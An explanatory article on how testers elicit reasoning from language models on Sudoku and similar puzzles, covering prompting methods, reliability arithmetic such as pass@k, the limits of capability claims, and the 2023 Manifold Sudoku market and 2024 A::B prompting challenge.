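# Eliciting Reasoning from Language Models on Puzzles, and How Reliable the Resulting Capability Claims Are

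## Prompts, reasoning and what a puzzle score measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. To test one, a person writes a prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including the instructions, any examples and the problem. The score depends on the model and also, sometimes heavily, on how the tester asked. Elicitation is the usual word for everything a tester does to get a model to show an ability it may have, including wording the prompt, giving the model extra thinking time, tools or repeated tries, and training it further. Researchers often study elicitation on logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

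Here is a small Sudoku, the example puzzle in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (2023):

```
3 . | . 2
1 . | 3 .
----+----
. 1 | . 3
4 . | . 1
```

The solver fills the blanks so that every row, column and 2×2 box holds each of the digits 1 to 4 once. The full-size game has a 9×9 grid, 3×3 boxes and the digits 1 to 9. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution.

A tester can give a model this grid with one of two prompts. One prompt ends with "Return only the completed grid." The other ends with "Work step by step, give a reason for each digit, then write the completed grid." The puzzle and the model are the same both times.

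*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) uses an answer-only prompt. The model must use the techniques of experienced human solvers, without code, and give only the final solution, so it has nowhere to write the requested reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved none of 1,000 full-size puzzles and got 27.5% of the cells right.

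Mathematics allows a better paired comparison. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) began each answer for the model and cut it off a few words later, then asked the same questions again with room to write out the working. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship and the most accurate of their 36 models, scored 16 percentage points higher on competition problems when it had that room.

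The two simplest deductions in Sudoku are enough to solve the small grid. The first starts from a cell. Row 3, column 1 must be 2, because its column already has 1, 3 and 4. The second starts from a digit. The bottom-left box is missing a 3 and has two empty cells, one in row 3 and one in row 4. Row 3 already has a 3, so the 3 goes in row 4, column 2. Checking that cell alone would not be enough, because it could also hold a 2 while both cells are empty.

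*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) expresses both deductions as counts. The first is the number of digits that a cell's row, column and box still allow in it. The second is the smallest number of places left for a digit in any of those three units. When either count reaches 1, the digit is forced. Repeating the moves gives the rows 3412, 1234, 2143 and 4321 from top to bottom. Harder puzzles also need moves that only rule digits out. The solver program used in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) has seven strategies, five of which place no digit.

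### One token at a time

A model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a word, and in a Sudoku grid it is usually a single digit. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including its own reply, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. This can continue until the text fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

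That loop never deletes text. If a model begins the small grid with 3 1, the wrong 1 stays, and every later digit continues a text that contains it. The model can only write a correction further on. In an excerpt in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for visual Sudoku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "My step 20 was wrong," went back to step 19 and later started over. Such corrections don't guarantee a valid solution. In the same error analysis, Gemini wrote that every row, column and box was valid, but returned a grid with two 2s in column 6.

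An answer-only reply has no room even for that, and it also makes the model fill in the blanks from left to right and top to bottom. This order does no harm on the 4×4 grid, because each blank has only one possible digit by the time the model reaches it. On a 9×9 grid, the first blank may depend on many deductions about other cells, and the model has to commit to a digit before writing any of them.

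Shah and colleagues trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) on Sudoku from scratch and compared two orders of filling in the cells. The model trained to fill cells in reading order got 58.6% of cells right but solved only 7.2% of puzzles. The model trained to fill them in the order in which a solver program had deduced them solved 87.2% of puzzles.

Written steps also compensate for the network's fixed number of layers, which limits how many deductions can build on one another before the model produces a token. Once the model has written "row 3, column 1 is 2", it can use that result when producing later tokens, so the reply serves as working memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can. *The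 Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little to the range of problems a transformer can solve, while a number proportional to that length adds more.

Those results concern what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every transformer, regardless of training, replacing the written steps with filler on tasks that need a long run of dependent steps lowers accuracy to what a shallow computation could reach. The theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit, so it gives no exact figure for a 9×9 grid.

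Their experiments support the same conclusion. Erasing the steps lowered open reasoning models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Shuffling the sentences did not lower scores, but shuffling the tokens lowered them as much as erasing the steps did. Some of that loss is less informative than it looks, because the finished reasoning text often states the answer, which the model also loses when the text is gone.

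### Why testers use puzzles

Puzzle solutions are easy to check. A short program can confirm that a finished 9×9 grid keeps the original clues and that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes holds nine different digits. No expert has to read the reasoning, and the check can ignore any statement in the model's output that the answer is correct, as in the case of Gemini's two 2s.

Puzzles are also plentiful. Shah and colleagues had 1.9 million after filtering. When ordinary Sudoku feels too familiar, people invent new rules for it. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) drew on a community of puzzle setters who publish hundreds of variants a day, each with its own constraints. Even a combination of well-known rules can require a solving idea that appears in no earlier puzzle, so memorised patterns help less. The puzzles are still compact, and each has one solution that a program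 can verify.

Puzzle length also affects the score. A full-size Sudoku may need 50 placements, and a solver that gets 49 of them right has not solved it. GPT-4o got 27.5% of cells right but solved no puzzles. Puzzles are therefore a severe test of sustained accuracy, but the score is coarse, because two models with 0% may be very different distances from a solution.

### Ways to elicit a solution

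Perhaps the most familiar method is to put worked examples into the prompt before the real question, but this does not always work. Shah and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro four solved Sudokus and asked them to solve a fifth. Over 3,000 such trials, neither model completed a puzzle, and both got around 10% of cells right, close to the rate expected from guessing. Examples also affect the length of a model's answers. When Ariel and colleagues showed models five arithmetic questions with bare answers, the share of replies longer than a few words fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy dropped by 5.7 points. A very detailed example can have the opposite effect. Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) found this in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, where they wrote out every change of state for GPT models to imitate.

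A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put such steps into eight worked examples and more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on a set of school mathematics problems. Small models gained nothing. To find out why the steps helped, they had a model write dots instead of the steps, and separately had it write the steps after the answer. Both versions did about as well as plain prompting, so neither the extra tokens nor a reminder of relevant knowledge explains the gain. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got large improvements without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

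That sentence matters less now, because models reason without it. On the logic questions in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), models from December 2023 usually wrote just "True" or "False", while models from 2024 wrote roughly a hundred times as many tokens under the same instructions. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) never to show working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Qwen4-Max's gain of 16 points shrinks to 2.7 when the baseline is a polite request for the answer alone. A recent model's "answer-only" score may therefore reflect a good deal of reasoning.

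A tester can also spread the puzzle over several exchanges with fixed multi-turn prompts. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), the opening prompt contains a picture of the board and a request for exactly one placement. The next prompt gives either a verdict on whether the move was valid or feedback from a constraint-solving program. Seely and colleagues had models commit to at least one digit per turn, showed them the updated board, and ended the test at the first wrong digit. Models could backtrack freely in their reasoning before committing. Fixing the prompts in advance matters because a tester who improvises replies can steer the model toward the solution without noticing.

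Search over partial solutions adds a way to undo wrong steps, which the model lacks. The system in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* keeps every partly filled board in a tree. The model proposes the next board, an ordinary program checks it against the rules, and a controller goes back to the previous board if the check fails or if more than five continuations have led nowhere. The program around the model, called a scaffold, stores and checks the boards, so how much credit the model deserves for a success is open to question.

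Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and many have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much they think. Later benchmarks show that raising it can lift puzzle scores a lot. Ariel and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Published results often omit the setting. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of papers that evaluate language models, found that only 21% of the full texts on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on.

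Code execution lets the model write and run a program, which makes ordinary Sudoku trivial. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that conventional constraint solvers are far stronger at these puzzles than the networks they trained. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning* reports that small models that could call the solver Z3 came close to perfect scores on other logic problems, using about a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek. Success with code shows that the model can state the rules to a computer. That ability is useful, but a tester who wants to measure deduction in text has to forbid code execution and check that the model didn't use it.

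The term "elicitation" fits training least well, because fine-tuning (a little further training) may teach a model something new instead of bringing out something it could nearly do already. The score afterwards looks the same in either case. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for distinguishing the two. The Sudoku networks of Shah and colleagues were clearly taught, since they had no abilities before training.

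### The arithmetic of reliability

A model's reliability is how often it succeeds on fresh problems of one kind under a fixed procedure. Suppose a puzzle has 50 blanks and the model fills each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the whole puzzle with probability p⁵⁰, which is about 8% when p is 0.95, 61% when p is 0.99, and 95% when p is 0.999. A jump from 8% to 61% of puzzles solved can look like a new ability, even though accuracy per blank has only risen from 95% to 99%.

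Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for the number of steps at which the chance of finishing a task without a mistake falls to s. This is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance, it is about 69 steps at an accuracy of 0.99 and about 693 at 0.999.

The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects its mistakes, and neither assumption holds up well. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named words each turn and had the model add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning, yet accuracy per turn fell as it went on. Accuracy fell further when the experimenters inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Models seem to continue in the style of the preceding text, including its errors. Reasoning models did not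 show this effect. They also completed many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at even four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. In Sudoku, the success rate could be above or below pⁿ, because a wrong digit spoils the deductions that rest on it but a correct grid gets easier as it fills.

Repeated tries can be scored in two more ways, and it is easy to quote the more flattering one. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1−(1−p)ᵏ, called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ, called pass^k. With p = 0.61 and k = 8, pass@k is over 99.9% and pass^k is about 2%.

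*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which proposed pass^k, measured a similar case. GPT-4o completed about 61% of simulated shop-service tasks on one try, and about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each independent try, the all-eight figure would be about 2%. It was higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, and the easy tasks raise the all-eight average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general inequality. If tries share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty or a common prompt, and p is the chance of success under that condition, then the average of pᵏ is at least the k-th power of the average p.

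*Claw-Eval* (2026) notes that a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k means a model can sometimes do a task but not consistently. Many papers don't report enough for readers to see that gap. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes related work for often reporting only the single-try score, too often from a single run. This omission matters because consistency may not rise in step with accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They use "reliability" broadly, to include how models handle rephrased instructions and whether a model's confidence matches its results.

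Small samples also make capability claims less reliable. Ten failures in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%. If the true rate is p, ten straight failures have probability (1−p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1−0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm. A model that solves a quarter of such puzzles would therefore still fail all ten about 6% of the time. By the same reasoning, ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

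The textbook error bar doesn't help here because it shrinks to zero width when every result is the same. This is one reason *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other intervals for small tests. One of them, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0 to about 28% for the success rate after ten failures.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

Successes and failures are very different evidence about ability, though the arithmetic treats them alike. One valid success shows that the ability exists under those conditions, while a failure shows only that this procedure did not bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible.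 In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a benchmark's original test. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Gringras and Salahshoor treat a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one test configuration.

A success may not be valid evidence of capability, because it can come from luck or contamination. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers to mathematics problems and found two in which faulty reasoning had reached the right number by coincidence. Blind guessing will never complete a 9×9 Sudoku grid, but many puzzles have short answers, and a tester who reports only the best of many attempts makes a lucky success more likely. Contamination occurs when the test problems or their solutions are in the model's training data.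 Testers can avoid it by using new puzzles, but this helps little with very small ones, since only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids exist.

Help may also come from the prompt. For a small OpenAI model, *DIVE* (2026) includes a Sudoku prompt that explains how to compute the candidates for each cell, lists which conditions count as a contradiction, and tells the model to backtrack. Solving puzzles with this prompt shows that a model can carry out a long procedure accurately, but the score doesn't measure whether it would have found the procedure itself.

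When several competent testers have tried examples, long reasoning, feedback and search, and a model still fails on hundreds of fresh puzzles, it is reasonable to doubt that it has the ability, though no number of failures proves that it doesn't. Some narrow claims have firmer support. The theorem by He and colleagues sets an upper bound on what any transformer can do with a strongly serial task when it may not write down its steps. Rewording an answer-only prompt can't raise that bound, but the bound no longer applies once the model may write its steps down.

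## The 2023 search for a prompt that solves easy Sudoku

In 2023 a user called Mira opened a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. The question was whether anyone would find a prompt that lets GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, solve easy Sudoku puzzles.

Manifold's *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well* later restated Mira's rule for a valid prompt. Colossal Cave is a 1976 text game in which the player types one- or two-word commands and carries treasures back to the starting room. As in "the Sudoku market", a prompt could consist only of introductory material followed by a series of fixed turns. A script had to be able to pass text between the game and the model without human involvement. The question also ruled out plug-ins, calls to outside programs and hints about the current state of the game,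 but it didn't attribute those conditions to Mira. It doesn't give the success rate Mira required, the outcome of the Sudoku market, or the winning prompt, if there was one.

### Why the rules took this form

Without the ban on outside programs, a model could have solved any ordinary Sudoku by running code. This was a practical concern in 2023 because OpenAI had just added plug-ins to ChatGPT. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Secretly Unveils GPT-4-32K API* lists the mathematics software company Wolfram Research among the first suppliers. The Colossal Cave creator wanted to test "the capabilities of an unaided neural network", and also banned training a custom model for the game.

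Even hints that seem harmless can let a program finish a Sudoku when all the skill comes from the human giving them. Suppose the human writes only "go on" after a right digit and "look again" after a wrong one. Each cell in a full-size grid has nine possible digits, so it needs at most eight corrections. A program that simply counted from 1 to 9 in each cell would finish a puzzle with 50 blanks after at most 400 corrections.

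Fixing the prompt's text in advance prevents that and lets anyone rerun the prompt on fresh puzzles. (Publishing a prompt also lets rivals copy it, so a prize contest in April 2024 had entrants post a cryptographic fingerprint of theirs first.) A fixed prompt could still contain the answers if the puzzles were small enough. At one token per digit, all 288 completed 4×4 grids take up 4,608 tokens, so a prompt for the standard version of GPT-4, which has a window of about 8,000 tokens, could list them all and ask for the one that matches. Full-size Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, which is far too many to list, so a fixed prompt can only describe a method for solving the puzzles.

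One exception in the Colossal Cave market is open to argument. To save tokens, a turn could include simple information that a human player could get by typing a command, such as the current inventory. The nearest equivalent in Sudoku is a script that sends the latest grid back to the model. This seems harmless if the script only copies the grid that the model last wrote. But if the script keeps its own grid and enters the digits itself, it does part of the model's work, because keeping track of the grid is one of the things that was hard for models.

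### Prompting techniques in the spring of 2023

In an example on the programming blog HelloACM, ChatGPT answered a plain request for a Sudoku solution with a grid that still had two zeros, which marked empty cells. It said it had filled those two cells "with 0 and 0".

The technique that best fitted Mira's rule had been public since March 2023, when Jojic and colleagues showed that a GPT-3 model would carry out a whole algorithm if the prompt contained one run of it with the complete state written out after every step. The model continued the pattern on a new problem for as many rounds as that problem needed.

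One of their prompts was for puzzles that involve putting objects in order from a few clues, such as "The red book is to the right of the gray book." The worked example in the prompt has three objects, called x, y and z, and each gets a score from 1 to 3. The scores start at arbitrary values of x=2, y=3 and z=1. The first clue is that x is the biggest, so x swaps scores with y to get the 3. The second clue is that y is smaller than z, but y now has 2 and z has 1, so they swap too. The third clue, that x is bigger than y, already holds. Because something changed, the procedure goes through the clues again, and it stops after a round with no swaps.

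With this prompt the model solved 76% of puzzles with five objects. The best GPT-3 score in the records of BIG-bench, the benchmark that supplied the puzzles, was 32%, and guessing gets 20%. Because the 32% came from those records, comparing it with the 76% isn't a clean test of two prompts on one model. The procedure in the prompt was also faulty and could loop forever, in which case Jojic and colleagues took the answer after the fourth round. The 76% still about equalled the 77% scored by an earlier system that paired GPT-3 with a separate program for the probabilistic reasoning.

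Small differences between prompts had a large effect on accuracy. The same team wrote two prompts, using the same example list, that asked for the number of swaps in bubble sort, a method that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items. The model got 74% of new lists right with one prompt and 100% with the other, which also wrote the loop counter into the state.

They then tried GPT-4, which had just come out, on another textbook task, finding the length of the longest sequence of letters that two short strings share in the same order. When asked to show the algorithm, run it and report the result, GPT-4 was right 49% of the time, barely better than the 44% from always guessing the most common answer. Asking for intermediate steps raised this to 69%. The older GPT-3 reached 93% with the full-state prompt.

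Jojic and colleagues warned that when one model beats another, it may be because nobody has yet found the right prompt for the loser. They thought some hard benchmark tasks might be better suited to testing prompt engineers than models. Their own comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show that the older model was better at the task, because it used a laboriously built prompt for that model and two casual prompts for GPT-4. For the same reason, GPT-4's failures under ordinary prompts were weak grounds for betting NO on Mira's question.

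Long's *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, from May 2023, tested a search in which an ordinary program checks each board and backtracks. It used ten puzzles each at 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5, all much smaller than newspaper Sudoku, with rules for rows and columns but no boxes. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheaper relative of GPT-4. With this search, it solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of the 4×4 and eight of the 5×5 within a limit of 100 rounds.

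At the two larger sizes, prompting with the search solved 17 of 20 puzzles, while prompts with worked examples but no search solved about 10 of 20. Luck alone would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time, so the search probably helped. The model's contribution is harder to judge, because Long didn't report how the same program would do with random digits in place of the model's suggestions. On grids this small, random digits might do quite well.

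A system like that would probably have broken Mira's rule. Its prompts follow a fixed template with no human choosing the words, but the program's check of each board determines which board the model sees next, so the prompts carry information about the particular puzzle. A separate method with almost the same name, Tree of Thoughts, left more of the judgement to the model. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, GPT-4 evaluated its own partial solutions and decided where to go next, although an external module still organised the search. The method sometimes produced large gains on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 had solved only 4% of these puzzles.

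### One turn of a state-tracking prompt

The full-state technique might be applied to Sudoku under the fixed-text rule by giving the model the same instruction at every turn and for every puzzle: "Copy the latest grid. Take the empty cells in reading order. For each, list the digits in its row, column and box, then the digits left. At the first cell with one digit left, write it in. Copy the new grid and check that row, column and box for repeats."

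Here is what a correct reply would look like on a 4×4 puzzle, where "r1c4" means row 1, column 4:

```
GRID
. . 3 .
3 . . 2
. 1 . .
4 . . 1

r1c1: row 3; column 3 4; box 3.      Left: 1 2. Go on.
r1c2: row 3; column 1;   box 3.      Left: 2 4. Go on.
r1c4: row 3; column 2 1; box 3 2.    Left: 4.   Write 4.

GRID
. . 3 4
3 . . 2
. 1 . .
4 . . 1

CHECK row 3 4; column 4 2 1; box 3 4 2. No repeats.
```

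Copying the grid puts the current position near where the model uses it, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from placements scattered over several pages. Later chess experiments support this. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play much better chess by giving it three worked examples and instructing it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

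Within each line, the digits in the row, column and box also have to come before the conclusion that depends on them. Jojic and colleagues recommended this order, along with keeping the wording and even the spacing identical throughout. They also advised letting the model write most of the example, with a human correcting its mistakes, because the model keeps to a format better than a person does.

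The check at the end catches repeated digits but can miss other mistakes. It would pass a 2 in row 1, column 1, which repeats nothing but makes the puzzle impossible, because column 1 would then need a 1 in row 3, which already has one. The same model also does the checking, so it may misread the grid the same way twice.

Repetition can also cause mistakes. Jojic and colleagues gave a GPT model a series of true lines such as "Because 2<3 is true", followed by "Because 2<1 is". The model strongly favoured "false" as the next word after a few true lines, but usually favoured "true" after more than seven. Similarly, if a Sudoku prompt makes a model produce a dozen lines ending in "Go on", the model could write "Go on" again when it reaches the cell it needs to find.

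To shorten the history, they used a script that sends only the original prompt and the latest state. On bubble sort this lowered the best prompt's accuracy from 100% to 95%, but it kept the text short enough for long procedures to finish.

This instruction works only while some cell has just one possible digit, which is presumably why the question was about easy puzzles. Harder puzzles may require the solver to guess and, if the guess is wrong, restore the grid to its state before the guess. Small models were still failing at this in 2025. In a *BeyondBench* case study, an open model with 4 billion parameters filled 12 of 45 blanks in a full-size puzzle. Its reasoning version filled 28, then tried to backtrack and lost track of the grid.

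### When help becomes the solution

The instruction above tells the model how to solve Sudoku, so one could object that its writer has already done most of what people mean by working out a puzzle. The writer chose the method, decided what to write down and broke the work into steps too small to get wrong. The remaining work is clerical. A computer from the 1970s could do it, and nobody would credit that computer with reasoning. A commenter on *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, a 2023 contest to find the shortest prompt that makes GPT-4 multiply six-digit numbers with over 75% accuracy, compared the exercise to eating soup with a fork, where a bigger fork gets more soup but making a spoon would be easier.

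The reply in the same thread was that people don't have a multiplication algorithm built in either. They learn one at school and carry it out on paper, and nobody credits the teacher with the answer. Similarly, a fixed Sudoku prompt contains nothing about the particular puzzle, so the model has to read every row, column and box itself, and a single misreading can ruin the grid. This clerical work was a real obstacle for early language models, which couldn't do it reliably even with instructions.

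To make the comparison with people fair, a related Manifold question, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, allowed the model the best prompt anyone could find and treated an hour of private teaching from an expert as the human equivalent. One trader had instead proposed testing people on Sudoku with only an explanation of the rules, and no tutorials, training or strategy guides. The creator, who held a bet on NO, answered that people should get some training because the model gets a carefully written prompt. The comparison seems fair if both sides are coached or neither is.

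In the same discussion, the creator counted a model as able to do a task if some prompt got it to solve three problems out of five. One commenter objected that this isn't what "able to solve" means in practice. At his company, a model interpreted date ranges correctly about 80% of the time, but they needed at least 99%. The creator replied that the standard can be written into the task, for instance by requiring ten easy Sudokus out of ten. A model with a 60% chance of solving each puzzle would solve all ten about 0.6% of the time.

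Whether a prompt helps too much is partly a matter of degree, and the multiplication contest used a sensible measure, the prompt's length. Its author noted that GPT-4 could already write correct code for multiplying large numbers, and wanted to know how little prompting it needed to use that ability. The shortest prompt that works gives an upper limit on that amount. One shortened version failed, but another commenter got results most of the time from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, with a prompt about half as long as the original. A later Manifold question, on a piece-fitting puzzle called Lonpos, set a limit of 300 words.

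Mira asked whether a prompt could be found, so a prompt with a full solving procedure is a fair entry. Showing that GPT-4 could find the procedure itself would require a short prompt that states only the rules.

Failed attempts can also mislead. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, a post on a statistics blog, Bob (2023) taught the model step by step, as one might teach a person, and got it to multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. His original title also said that it couldn't do four-digit multiplication, but he removed that claim when he realised he had shown only that his own prompt didn't work.

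### Who could test a long prompt

Few people could properly test a long Sudoku prompt on GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. When the model came out in March, subscribers to the $20-a-month version of ChatGPT could use it and everyone else had to join a waiting list, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Subscribers had to type or paste each turn by hand. Running a script required the API, the interface through which programs call the model, and the API had its own waiting list. In an email to people on that list, which a user copied into the forum thread *How long is GPT4 wait list*, OpenAI promised priority to developers who had already built with its API and to anyone who contributed an accepted test to its collection of model evaluations. Business customers could also apply through Microsoft.

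Subscribers were limited to 100 messages per four hours at launch, according to users in *GPT-4 is OpenAI’s most advanced system (and it's here...)*, and later to 25 per three hours, according to a complaint in *GPT-4 is here! OpenAI's newest language model*. A prompt that places one digit per message needs about 50 messages for a full-size puzzle. Under the later limit, a subscriber could test about four puzzles a day even when sending messages around the clock, which is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

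Developers with API access had to consider length and price. The standard GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens. A second version took 32,000, but in March it was only in trials (Pike, 2023, *32K of Context in Your Pocket*). OpenAI's email warned people to expect the smaller version first, and some developers on the waiting list got the larger one only later. The smaller version cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 reply tokens (TechBriefly, 2023), and Microsoft charged twice as much for the larger one.

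A rough calculation for Sudoku might assume a 2,000-token introduction, a fixed instruction of 50 tokens, replies of 300 tokens each and a puzzle with 50 blanks. The conversation then grows by 350 tokens a turn and reaches 19,500 by the end. It overflows the smaller version after about 17 digits. It fits in the larger one, but the script has to resend the whole conversation at every turn, which adds up to about 531,000 prompt tokens and $34 per puzzle. Sending only the introduction and the latest grid reduces the cost to about $4.40 per puzzle on the smaller version. A test on 50 puzzles would cost around $1,700 with the whole conversation resent and $220 with only the introduction and latest grid.

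So the people best placed to try long prompts were developers with early access and a budget, and they had good reason to prefer prompts that trimmed the conversation history. A program could also run up a large bill by accident. In the forum thread *It looks like GPT-4-32k is rolling out*, one user calculated that a program looking for a nut-free cake recipe had requested 1.9 million tokens, which would have cost $116 on the larger version.

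In July, OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to developers in general, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-4 API now available to all, as OpenAI goes all-in on chat*. However, a user in *Where is GPT-4 API waiting list?* got access only by creating a second account and paying $10 in advance.

The limit on length mostly disappeared on November 6, 2023, at OpenAI's first developer conference. Manifold's *OpenAI DevDay predictions* records the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a context window of more than 100,000 tokens (128,000, according to one trader) and a price cut. A 128,000-token window could hold the 19,500-token Sudoku conversation six times. ChatGPT still had a message cap. In a reply in *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, OpenAI attributed the cap, by then 40 messages per three hours, mainly to scarce computing power.

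A prompt that had run out of context in the summer could therefore succeed unchanged in November. But GPT-4 Turbo was also a new model, so a success with it would not show whether the older GPT-4 could have solved the same puzzles with a larger context window.

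## The A::B prompting challenge of April 2024

A year after Mira's Sudoku question, a similar argument involved real money. In early April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin posted on Twitter what he called a simple puzzle that GPTs would never solve. He used "GPTs" to mean any transformer-based language model, whichever company made it. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* quotes his post in full. He wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, yet every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that these models can't reason outside their training data and will never develop new science.

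Taelin then offered $10,000 to anyone whose prompt proved him wrong. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, he made the narrower claim that transformers of any size would never carry out long symbolic manipulations. He thought such manipulations were necessary for learning new concepts and proving hard theorems, and he expected AI with a different design to manage them eventually.

The puzzle itself is tiny. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, defines a system with four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (He calls them tokens, but a language model may need more than one of its own tokens to read each.) The # marks the side a symbol faces, so A# faces right and #A faces left. Whenever two neighbours face each other, the solver applies one of four rules:

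```
A# #A   becomes   nothing
B# #B   becomes   nothing
A# #B   becomes   #B A#
B# #A   becomes   #A B#
```

Equal letters delete each other and different letters swap places. The solver continues until no two neighbours face each other. Here is the seven-symbol example from Taelin's first post, worked by hand:

```
A# B# B# #A B# #A #B    start
A# B# #A B# B# #A #B    swap
A# #A B# B# B# #A #B    swap
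B# B# B# #A #B          delete A# #A
B# B# #A B# #B          swap
B# B# #A                delete B# #B
B# #A B#                swap
#A B# B#                swap, finished
```

The order of the moves doesn't affect the result, because a symbol faces only one neighbour at a time, so two pairs can never compete for it. One can also find the result without swapping, by treating A# and #A as opening and closing brackets, crossing out the ones that match while ignoring the Bs, and then doing the same for the Bs. The surviving left-facing symbols go first, followed by the surviving right-facing ones, each group in its original order. In the example, this leaves #A, B#, B#. The contest prompts described below all make the moves one by one instead, which is the method Taelin's claim was about.

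The longest possible run for 12 symbols starts with six A# followed by six #B. Each A# has to pass every #B, which takes 36 swaps. Taelin put the average for random instances at 6 steps.

### What the rules guarded against

Each entry was a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens. Taelin would give it to the model as standing instructions, followed by one random 12-symbol instance. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, such instances, so no entry could list them all with their answers. A prompt could contain anything, including research papers, code, worked examples, offers of money to the model, and threats against its friends.

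The model had to solve the instance in one reply of up to 32,000 tokens and put the final string between solution tags. This was stricter than the fixed series of turns that Mira had allowed, and it prevented a person or script from correcting the model midway. Taelin banned code execution and internet access because a few lines of code solve the puzzle. He banned training on the puzzle because the dispute was over whether a model could pick up a new problem from a prompt. The model also had to be public and already released, so that anyone could rerun a winning entry and no company could prepare a model for the contest.

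To stop rivals copying one another, entrants first posted a hash of their prompt in a comment, then revealed the prompt on the day of the deadline, April 10. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, almost any change to the text gives a completely different one, and working out the text from its hash is infeasible. A matching hash therefore proves that the exact prompt existed when the entrant posted the comment. The earliest comment whose prompt solved 45 of 50 instances would win. Taelin planned to release his testing program only after the deadline, so contestants had to build their own tests.

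### How the successful prompts worked

The first entries solved about 10% of instances, and contestants passed 90% within 48 hours, according to the newsletter AI News in *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. Taelin announced that Bob, who posts as @futuristfrog, had beaten the challenge. A trader on the Manifold question said the winning model was Opus, meaning Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. Another trader who had looked at the solution called it "comically long and verbose".

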